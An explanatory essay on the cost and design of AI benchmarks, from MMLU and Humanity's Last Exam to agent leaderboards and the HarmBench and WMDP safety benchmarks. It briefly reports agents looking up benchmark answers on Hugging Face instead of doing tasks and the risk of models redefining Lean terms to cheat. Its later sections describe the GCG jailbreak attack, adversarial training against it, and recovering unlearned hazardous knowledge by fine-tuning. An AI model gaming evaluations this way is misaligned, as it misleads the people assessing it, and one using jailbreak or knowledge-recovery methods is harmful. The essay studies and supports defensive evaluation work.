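| Online workers without special training | 34.5 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on other question sets | 48.9 |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8 |

The team estimated the expert figure rather than testing a group of experts. Where they could find results from the real exams, they used the 95th-percentile score, such as about 87% on the medical licensing questions. Where they couldn't, they made an educated guess.

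MMLU follows most of the rules in the Center for AI Safety's guide. Its headline result is one number, the average over all subjects, because researchers won't remember or report a long list of scores. It has a clear floor at 25% and a clear ceiling. Scores started low, so researchers could see that there was progress to be made. The finished benchmark needs no human graders. The guide also recommends that builders show a new technique improving on the baseline. The MMLU team had no new technique, but UnifiedQA served a similar purpose by beating the largest GPT-3 with less than a tenth as many parameters.

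This close fit is weak evidence for the rules, because Hendrycks wrote the guide, with help from Woodside, after MMLU had succeeded. But Wei, who built benchmarks at Google, came up with much the same rules. He can't think of a great benchmark without a single-number score, and he thought the first version of HELM had far too many metrics and subsets. He liked BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but found it very inconvenient to run because some tasks needed token probabilities and others needed written answers, so testers had to set up two kinds of software.

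According to the guide, so many benchmarks fail because their qualities multiply rather than add up. A benchmark that is well designed in every other way can still have no influence if it is awkward to install or too expensive to run. Even relying on a software package that some companies ban for security reasons can shrink its audience. Much of the effort in building a good benchmark therefore goes into dull work on code and documentation, which a student under pressure to publish has little reason to do well.

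### How developers came to report MMLU

The team put the questions and code online for anyone to use. They had tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which provided the token probabilities they needed.

MMLU became famous because other people tested their models on it. In Wei's account, a successful benchmark usually has a major paper that claims a victory on it, and for MMLU those papers presented Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models, and Flan-PaLM from Google. *UL2* (2022), another Google paper, is a more ordinary example of a company using the student-assembled test to show that its model was better than earlier ones. It reports that Google's 20-billion-parameter model scored 39.2% on MMLU, against 36.9% for the better of two versions of a model called T0 and 27.5% for a version of Google's older T5.

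The developers paid for those runs, which helps a university group's budget. Once a benchmark becomes standard, its builders don't have to test each new model, so they spend little after publication.

Getting to that point can take salesmanship. Wei usually offers to run his benchmarks on other people's models, since people whose models do well will promote the test. He also suggests winning over managers, who can ask their staff to use it. When he built MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, he worked with a colleague from another Google team, where the test became fairly popular. An academic has no managers inside a developer to win over and may not be able to afford to test everyone else's models, though MMLU spread without those advantages. The subject also limits the audience. Wei once made a benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue, and it received only 40 citations.

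### How many questions are enough

The number of items determines how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly, and the tester draws n of them at random. The model's score will vary from one draw to another, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model at 50% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. In 95% of random draws of that many questions, the score would fall within about 0.8 points of the true value.

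A comparison between two models is less certain because both scores vary. If each model gets its own random set of n questions and both have an accuracy near p, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For a one-point difference to count as significant at the usual 95% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01²

For a one-point difference between two models to be statistically significant, each model must answer about 6,900 questions if their accuracy is near 90%, and about 19,200 if it is near 50%, where scores vary most. With that many questions, a true one-point difference would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many.

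The Center for AI Safety also wants builders to be able to detect a 1% improvement reliably, but says a few thousand items are usually enough. Wei recommends at least 1,000, and perhaps more for multiple choice. Both recommendations can be this low because people compare models by giving them the same questions.

When both models answer the same questions, a hard question counts against both of them, and an easy one helps both. Neither changes the gap. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. If d is the share of such questions, the number needed for a one-point gap is roughly

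n = 1.96² × d / 0.01²

Comparing two models takes about 3,800 questions if they disagree on 10% of them, and about 1,900 if they disagree on 5%. If two models with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 18% of the questions, and the formula would again give 6,900.

The advice to use a few thousand questions is therefore sensible for comparing two versions of the same model, which mostly fail on the same questions. That number may be too low for comparing models from different companies, and it is often too low for scores near 50%. The calculation also covers only the chance involved in which questions are sampled, and not changes in the prompt, which can move a score by more than a point.

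A benchmark's sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. That was feasible for MMLU, where a student could copy each question in a few minutes, but it is much harder when a specialist needs hours to write each one.

### Questions that only experts can write

By early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU. Ready-made exam questions were no longer hard enough to test their knowledge, so anyone who wanted a harder test had to commission new questions.

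Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA (*Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A*) so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how GPQA's builders checked this. They gave the questions to skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. These people got 34% right. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions in which they later recognised a flaw.

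Having one non-expert check each of GPQA's 448 questions, at half an hour per question, would take 224 hours, and GPQA used several non-experts per question. GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, keeps only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Many people now report the score on this subset, so more than half of the questions that specialists wrote don't count towards the best-known result.

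*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a joint project of CAIS and the data company Scale AI, applied a similar approach on a much larger scale. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions, and most of these contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, based on recent research on medieval pronunciation.

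Contributors first tested their questions on several leading models. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. In the first round, one to three reviewers gave feedback on each question to help the contributor improve it. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the best questions. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 attempts, and the organisers kept another set private.

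The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Spread over the 2,500 public questions, this is $200 each, excluding the reviewers' time, the organisers' salaries and the cost of running the models. But only 550 questions could win a prize, so at least 1,950 of the public questions earned no cash. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, and for many contributors that was the reward. Academics value authorship more than most people do, and it costs the organisers nothing to offer.

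Hendrycks was also a senior author of this project, but its approach fits poorly with his guide. The Center for AI Safety advises builders to spend more time searching the internet if they think they need millions of dollars, and warns that an idea with no relevant data online may not be a good one. That advice worked for MMLU. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers rejected questions that a quick search could answer, so free online material was of little use to them. A university group can still follow the older advice in a field where models perform badly on existing material, but it can no longer expect practice exams to challenge the best models.

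A smaller set of expensive questions also gives less precise results. The table shows the smallest gap between two models that would be significant at the 95% level if each model had its own sample of questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap near 50% accuracy (points) | Gap near 90% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| GPQA, all questions | 448 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
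| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| One MMLU subject | 100 | 13.9 | 8.3 |

Asking both models the same questions narrows these gaps, but a lead of two or three points on GPQA Diamond still means little. Wei calls GPQA a good test but finds it hard to use because scores vary with the prompt.

### The trouble with low starting scores

Humanity's Last Exam met the rule about low starting scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, because they had removed questions that existing models could answer. They also acknowledge that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

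The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, objects to this kind of filtering. Suppose a builder tests a model on a pool of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong, so that the model scores 0% on the benchmark. A second model that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently of the first would score 70%, which would look like a huge improvement. In practice models tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is smaller, but some of the early gains on any benchmark of this kind will come from the filter.

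I think the objection is right about filtering but gives little reason to avoid hard questions as such. GPQA used human performance to decide which questions were hard, which doesn't create the same illusion. shash42 suggests that benchmark builders try to raise the score themselves before release, for example by fine-tuning a small model on similar questions or asking a coding agent to look for loopholes. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues trained a simple classifier on the answer options alone to measure how often a model could pick the right answer without seeing the question. This kind of checking takes skill and patience but not much computing power, so a university group can do it well.

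### When every attempt costs money

A multiple-choice test is cheap to run even on an expensive model. If each MMLU prompt, including the five worked examples, is 700 tokens long, the whole test takes just under 10 million tokens. At prices from September 2025, that would cost about $1 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, and about $150 on Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models.

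Tests of agents cost more. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program called a scaffold connects the model to its tools. The model rereads the growing record of the task at each step, so a single attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

To compare agents under the same conditions, the Princeton-led *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 9 models on 9 existing benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average, not including the cost of building the benchmarks.

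*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800 in API fees. By then the leaderboard had 242 results, each for one agent on one benchmark, which had cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each. The cost depends heavily on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that on one test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%.

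The labour may be a bigger obstacle than the fees. Before HAL, setting up a single agent benchmark could take someone a week, and running it one task after another could take several more. The team wrote software that spreads the work over hundreds of rented machines, which cut the running time to hours. They also had to deal with changes made by the model providers. An update to OpenAI's API removed one setting for two models and broke several scaffolds. Some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so two runs under the same model name might not be comparable.

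Mistakes are also more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that a scaffold for an airline customer-service test had leaked data to the agent, and they had to throw the results away. Other agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. The team could not have found either problem from the scores alone. They used a language model to search the agents' logs, which MMLU's builders did not have to do.

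High costs also lead builders to make smaller tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a command line, has only 89 tasks. Its operators run each agent on every task five times to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs, but a different set of 89 tasks might still have favoured a different agent.

### Unsolved mathematics as a test

The most expensive runs in this range are on FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives each model one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A full run therefore has a budget of $20,400 per model, about 25 times the median cost of running an agent through eight HAL benchmarks.

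Of the first five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, for a score of 3%. Separate attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts with Astra at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The $20,000 seems to be the intended budget, not the actual cost. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of an older model, and Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom note that attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. About 65 attempts reached it, so the run must have cost about $36,000 or more. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices.

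By the usual standard, the difference between solving two problems and solving none is not statistically significant. If Astra and a rival were equally good, and only one of them solved each of two problems, there would be a one in four chance that Astra solved both. Astra solved one of these problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its success on them wasn't luck, but the repeated attempts don't show how it would do on another 68 problems. Mathematicians care about a solution to any of these problems regardless of how the models rank, which is a good reason to build a test that would otherwise be far too small.

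The benchmark also avoids human graders by requiring models to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. By contrast, First Proof, another project that tests models on research mathematics, used thirty expert referees to judge 39 submissions, assigning two or three to each. Its organisers would have to repeat this grading for every new system.

Lean makes grading cheap, but it excludes some problems and makes others harder. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find a correct proof but run out of money before formalising it. Testers also have to guard against cheating, such as a model redefining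 a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true.

The supply of test items also shrinks over time. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or models had solved 17 of the problems by October 2026. Testers will have to drop these problems from comparisons once a model's training data may include the solutions.

### What universities have, and what they lack

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. New datasets appeared in 16 of the 44 industry papers (36%) and 10 of the 50 academic ones (20%), the reverse of what one might expect if academics have a natural advantage in making test data. Academics did more work on interpreting and analysing existing systems, with 11 papers to industry's 5. Aitken and colleagues suggest that industry can better afford to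 compile and label data.

The result deserves some weight, but less than it looks from the percentages. With so few papers, the gap is not quite statistically significant (p is about 0.08 on a standard test). Aitken and colleagues also counted a paper as industry if even one author worked for a company, so a dataset that five doctoral students built with one Google researcher counts as industry. And a new dataset may be for training rather than testing. Still, the study undermines the idea that companies leave data collection to universities because it is cheap or unglamorous.

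A university can supply people who know a subject well enough to write a question about hummingbird tendons and to notice when the answer is wrong. It also has students who can spend months collecting and checking items, and it can reward outside contributors with authorship. MMLU and much of Humanity's Last Exam relied mainly on these resources. They are hard for a developer to buy in every field at once, although Scale AI's part in Humanity's Last Exam shows that money can help bring them together.

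Universities are short of software engineers who stay for years, money to test each new model, and access to models before release. FrontierMath Erdős needed all three. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose its problems from the 652 open ones on the website he runs, and Epoch AI could not easily have replaced his judgement about which ones matter. He also checked the formal statements that AI had drafted for 18 of the conjectures. The other 50 statements came from a library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI ran the tests, including those on a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Bloom could not easily have done the whole project with a university grant.

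The type of test therefore matters a great deal to a group planning its next year. The group can feasibly build a set of a few thousand questions in a field its members know, and developers who adopt it will pay to run it. An agent benchmark is a longer commitment. At the median cost of $800 for HAL's eight benchmarks, adding twenty new agents a year would cost about $16,000 in fees, not including pay for anyone who repairs the scaffolds.

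## HarmBench and WMDP as safety benchmarks

CAIS and its university partners released HarmBench in February 2024 and WMDP a month later. HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests when someone is trying hard to make it comply. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Each team also released a new safety method with its benchmark. Outsiders have had more than two years to adopt the benchmarks, the methods or both, so the pair is a useful check on the advice to build evaluations.

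### Nine ways to test a refusal

Developers train their models to refuse requests for things like malicious software. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. By 2023 researchers had written many programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, and each new paper claimed good results for its own program. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different test set-ups in this literature. Six of them are enough to show the problem:

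| Harmful requests in the test | How the researchers decided whether an attack had worked |
|---|---|
| A public set called AdvBench | A program searched the response for set phrases, mainly to detect refusals |
| 50 requests from AdvBench | GPT-4 read the prompt, the response and a description of the harmful behaviour |
| 42 requests | GPT-4 read the prompt and the response, but no description |
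| 40 requests | People read the responses |
| 100 requests | A small model trained for the purpose read the responses |
| 390 requests | ChatGLM, another language model, read the responses and descriptions |

The papers also rarely compared the same attacks, so nobody could say which attack was strongest or which model was hardest to break.

Some of the scoring rules were inaccurate. Mazeika's team tested several of them on random harmless paragraphs, which should never count as successful attacks. The phrase search used with AdvBench counted 72% of these paragraphs as successes, presumably because they contained no refusal. Changing only how much text the model was allowed to write could also move an attack's success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had no standard length. HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

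### How the HarmBench team chose and judged requests

The team began with the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which list what customers may not do with a model. They had GPT-4 condense these into one summary, and several of the researchers then wrote harmful behaviours by hand, using the summary as a guide. The final set has 510 behaviours in seven subject areas, such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment:

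- 200 are standard requests that need no further material.
- 100 are contextual requests that come with a passage of text. In one of them, the model receives a profile of a named voter and has to write her a personalised email containing a false claim about an election.
- 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.
- 110 come with an image.

The researchers tried to leave out requests that most people would make for innocent reasons. For example, a criminal might want a function that encrypts files, but so do ordinary programmers, and no developer would train a model to refuse it. The researchers also wanted many of the requests to be ones where a model helps more than a search engine. To check this, one of them took 20 random items from each of three sets and spent ten minutes on Google with each item. The searches found what was needed for 55% of the items from MaliciousInstruct, 50%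 from AdvBench and none from HarmBench's contextual requests. With one person searching and only 20 items per set, the true figure for the contextual requests could easily be 10%, but the difference from the older sets is too large to be luck.

A test of one attack on one model has three steps. The attack program turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the model responds, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. For N prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at behaviour y, the attack success rate is

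ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response and c is 1 if the classifier finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. A lower rate means a safer model.

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker wants, even if it does it badly, so malicious code with a bug still counts. Without this rule, a model could look safe merely because it is incompetent. Copyright requests follow a stricter rule, because it's hard to tell an attempt to recite a song from an original lyric in the same style. For these requests, a program checks the response for near matches to the protected text.

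For the other requests, the team needed a judge that would stay the same for years. GPT-4 was accurate, but OpenAI could change or withdraw it at any time, so the team trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, to imitate its verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 responses, added those on which the two models disagreed to the training data, and retrained the small model. The finished classifier matched human labels on 93% of about 600 responses, compared with 88% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 70% for the phrase search.

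To discourage cheating, HarmBench splits its behaviours into 100 for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test. It also includes a second classifier, trained for use during development, because researchers had tuned several earlier attacks against the same judge that later scored them.

Mazeika and colleagues then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, 24 of them open and nine closed. Every attack did badly against at least one model, but no model held up against all of them. Attacks using the contextual requests succeeded considerably more often than the others, although those were the requests a search engine couldn't answer. Within a family of models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger versions were no harder to break than smaller ones, but families differed greatly from one another. The team inferred that training data and procedures matter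 much more than size. An earlier, narrower study had suggested that larger models were harder to attack, so the wider comparison corrected a belief that could have led developers to expect scale to make models safer.

### R2D2, the training method released with HarmBench

The method that came with HarmBench, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), trains a model against attacks that keep adapting to it. The attacker is GCG, a program that two of the HarmBench authors had helped to invent. GCG adds a string of text to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. It works well but slowly, taking 20 minutes on one A100 (a high-end GPU) to produce a single test case for a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 gets around this by reusing unfinished attacks:

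1. The team sets up a pool of 180 test cases. Each pairs an attack prompt with the opening words of a compliant answer.
2. In each round they draw eight cases at random and improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model.
3. They adjust the model's weights to make it less likely to begin the compliant answer, more likely to refuse, and still good at ordinary conversation.
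4. Every 50 rounds they reset 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

Step 3 works by adding up three losses, which are numbers that training tries to reduce. The two that concern safety are

L_away = −log(1 − p(compliant opening | prompt))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | prompt)

If the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.9, the first loss is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is only 0.01, so further training can barely reduce it. The third loss is the usual loss for fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

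The team's 500 rounds of training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Making all 4,000 test cases from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. A university group can rent a machine like that for a day, so this was safety work relevant to frontier models on a small budget, though it was done on a small model.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 Chat, the most robust open models until then. Some of the 5.9% may be classifier errors, since the classifier also flagged 2% of the random harmless paragraphs. Averaged over all attacks, however, R2D2 ranked third in robustness, behind both Llama models. Its training helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrites the prompt.

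The R2D2 model may have lost more general ability than the HarmBench paper suggests. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, and the HarmBench team compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the same base model. But the team describes Zephyr 7B as the natural comparison for R2D2, and Zephyr scored 7.33 in the WMDP team's tests. That would make the loss 1.3 points rather than 0.5. The larger figure is also uncertain, because the two teams may have run MT-Bench differently, but the HarmBench paper's description of R2D2 as "preserving general performance" is generous.

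### Why WMDP asks about neighbouring knowledge

By 2024, developers were testing whether their models could help people make biological weapons or break into computers. These tests were private, and each covered only a few specific routes to an attack. Academics had no public way to show that a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model worked. Publishing the most dangerous questions and answers would have solved that problem, but it would also have taught attackers what they needed to know.

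*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) avoids this problem by testing precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. For instance, research on how viruses become more transmissible is a precursor to making a new one, and a malicious program has several components that an expert can ask about separately. A model that knows nothing about the surrounding field probably can't help with its most dangerous parts.

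WMDP's questions are four-option multiple choice, so anyone can score a model automatically and rescore it after changing it. This format makes a low score more informative than a high one. A low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, or may have memorised the papers from which the experts drew many of the biology questions.

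Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions. In each field, they set out the stages an attacker would go through, then wrote questions about the knowledge needed along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality and removed anything they considered too sensitive to publish. For biology and chemistry, which raised the most concern, two further specialists checked each question solely for sensitive information. Lawyers then checked the whole set against US export controls.

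| Field | Questions | GPT-4's score in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 82.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 55.3 |
| Chemistry | 408 | 64.7 |
| Total | 3,668 | |

The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 questions, so older scores may refer to a different set.

Building WMDP was a much bigger undertaking than building MMLU. It cost more than $200,000, or at least $55 per question. The total is about five times what the Princeton-led team spent on running its agent leaderboard, and a large sum for a university group with no partner. The WMDP paper lists 23 institutions, including Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the AI developer xAI.

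Li's team directly checked once whether the public questions are a fair substitute for the hazardous ones. They tested Zephyr 7B on 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive, before and after removing the model's knowledge of the subject. Both times, its accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. With 122 questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and the same experts had written both sets in the same format. The result is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous questions, but much weaker evidence that they can stand in for the ability to build anything.

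### RMU, the unlearning method released with WMDP

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, a jailbreak can't extract it, as it can when refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. The team's method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the numbers a network computes in each layer as it processes a token.

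1. The team collects a "forget" text on the dangerous subject and a "retain" text on everything else. For biology the forget text is made up of the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity it comes from relevant material on GitHub. The retain text is from Wikipedia. RMU never sees the questions themselves.
2. They pick one fairly early layer of the network and a random direction u, which stays fixed.
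3. They train the model so that, when it reads the forget text, its activations at that layer move towards a vector of chosen length in the direction u.
4. At the same time they penalise any change in its activations on the retain text.
5. They alternate between biology and cybersecurity until both are done, and change the weights of only three layers.

If h(t) stands for the original model's activations on token t and h′(t) for those of the changed model, the training reduces

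L = average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² on the forget text + α · average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² on the retain text

where c sets how far to push and α how strongly to protect everything else. The later layers can't make sense of the inflated activations, so the model loses its grip on the subject.

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing unlearning methods. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP and MMLU.

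| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| with LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| with SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| with SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| with RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Yi 34B | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| with RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |

RMU brings the hazardous scores close to guessing and lowers MMLU by one or two points. The older methods remove less and do much more damage. But the MMLU average doesn't show which subjects RMU damages. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, and its score on computer security dropped from 65.0% to 45.0%. Virology is one of 57 subjects, so if they all count equally, that drop lowers the average by less than half a point, though a medical student using the model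 would notice the loss.

WMDP left the chemistry questions out of its unlearning experiments because the team wasn't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. For cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers, the team suggested that developers give the public an unlearned model and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

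They also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. GCG made the original Yi 34B answer a dangerous question in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced only gibberish after 2,500, though the team tried only one question per field. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget text, however, its score on those questions recovered. They considered this acceptable for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can apply RMU last, but it means the method can't protect models with public weights. Later research has confirmed that people can often recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

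### What the paired methods do to the choice

Both teams built an evaluation and a method, and it's hard to see how they could have done either job properly without the other. Without HarmBench, R2D2 would have been one more defence with its own ad hoc test. Before WMDP, no public benchmark measured whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge. R2D2 and RMU, in turn, showed that a new technique could change the scores, which CAIS's guide for benchmark builders recommends showing.

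WMDP also helped its team improve their unlearning method. The first release included a method called CUT, which was meant to steer the model's activations towards those of a novice in the subject. When the team analyzed CUT, they found that the direction made no difference and that all of the benefit came from making the activations larger. They replaced the novice direction with a random one to get RMU, which is simpler and works equally well. Without a reliable score, they might have kept believing the original explanation.

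A win on a benchmark is weaker evidence when the winning team built the benchmark. R2D2 was trained against GCG, the attack against which it got its best results. The methods compared with RMU were also at a disadvantage, because the team had to adapt two of them from image classification, and one of these, SCRUB, is known to do badly without access to most of the data it should remove. The results may still be right, but the ranking needs confirmation from people who didn't build the benchmark.

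*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a newer unlearning method, UUE, with RMU on WMDP. UUE removed more biology and cybersecurity knowledge from both models in the comparison and preserved slightly more MMLU performance. This fits the case for evaluations, which predicts that a benchmark will stay in use after the methods tested on it are overtaken. It is unsurprising that a newer method outperformed a safeguard from early 2024, and RMU has remained useful as a baseline for more than two years. But serving as a baseline is not the same as protecting people, which was the safeguard's purpose. One of the two models in the comparison is Zephyr 7B, a small model far from the frontier that was also used in the original paper.

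WMDP was more expensive to develop than RMU, which complicates the usual advice that academics should build evaluations. RMU modifies three layers of an existing model, while WMDP took $200,000 and experts from 23 institutions. A group with a few GPUs and no biologists could have afforded to develop the method but not the benchmark. Such a group could not have produced the evidence for RMU without WMDP, but it can now that WMDP exists. This is an argument for some academics building benchmarks and many more using them.

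The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose director made the case for lasting datasets, has continued to publish both benchmarks and methods since WMDP. Its *AI Safety Research* page lists 15 technical papers after WMDP, up to September 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, eight present benchmarks, four present methods, and three are other kinds of studies.

### Who uses the two benchmarks

Someone uses a benchmark when they run it and report a score. The benchmark has influence when they act differently because of the score, such as by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or dropping a method that looked promising. Use is easy to find because people publish scores, but showing influence requires either a rule written in advance that ties an action to a score or an account of what changed after the score came in.

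Researchers use HarmBench a lot. In the Hugging Face list *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, the main classifier had about 13,500 downloads, the one for people developing attacks had about 1,050, and the one for requests with images had 41. Downloads are a rough measure, since one automated test system can download the same file hundreds of times, but the differences between the classifiers are more informative. Requests with images make up more than a fifth of the benchmark, and hardly anyone seems to run them with the classifier built for them.

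Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2024 Paper* (2026) ranks HarmBench seventh among papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. A ranking by an automated digest service is weak evidence of influence, but it fits the attention HarmBench gets in surveys of the field. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, because researchers can develop attacks and defences side by side.

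WMDP became a standard test for unlearning, and there is slight evidence that it influenced research. Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning undid their unlearning method on the benchmark, and they asked others to work on the problem. Five months later, a group including several of them released *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which presents a method meant to survive such fine-tuning. But these were largely the same people, who might have gone in that direction anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a group with no connection to WMDP had dropped its own plans after seeing the result.

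### What developers did with the scores

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for a coding model from Meta, next to three other models with public weights:

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |

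The report concludes that Code World Model does no better than similar open models. This is a sensible use of the benchmark, because if anyone can already download a model with more knowledge of dangerous biology, releasing one with less adds little risk of that kind. The biology result supports this argument well. In chemistry, the difference from Qwen3-Coder is far smaller than the margin of error, so the two are level. All three comparison models also score above the 82.2% that GPT-4, a closed model, got in biology in 2024, which gives some idea of how quickly this knowledge spread to models that no company controls.

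None of this shows whether the score affected Meta's decision to release the model. To know that, we would need to know what Meta would have done if the model had scored 95%. A company can include a benchmark in a safety report because the score affects its decision, because the score reassures readers after the decision, or because other companies report it, and the published report would look the same in each case.

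A developer's written policy is better evidence of a benchmark's influence than a reported score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework, which names WMDP as a test of hazardous knowledge alongside BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. xAI also says it may use MASK, a CAIS benchmark for honesty. So a developer's policy includes academic and non-profit tests. For thresholds, however, the quoted passage describes an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio. This private benchmark is apparently closer to setting the limit than the public WMDP, which helps to describe the risk.

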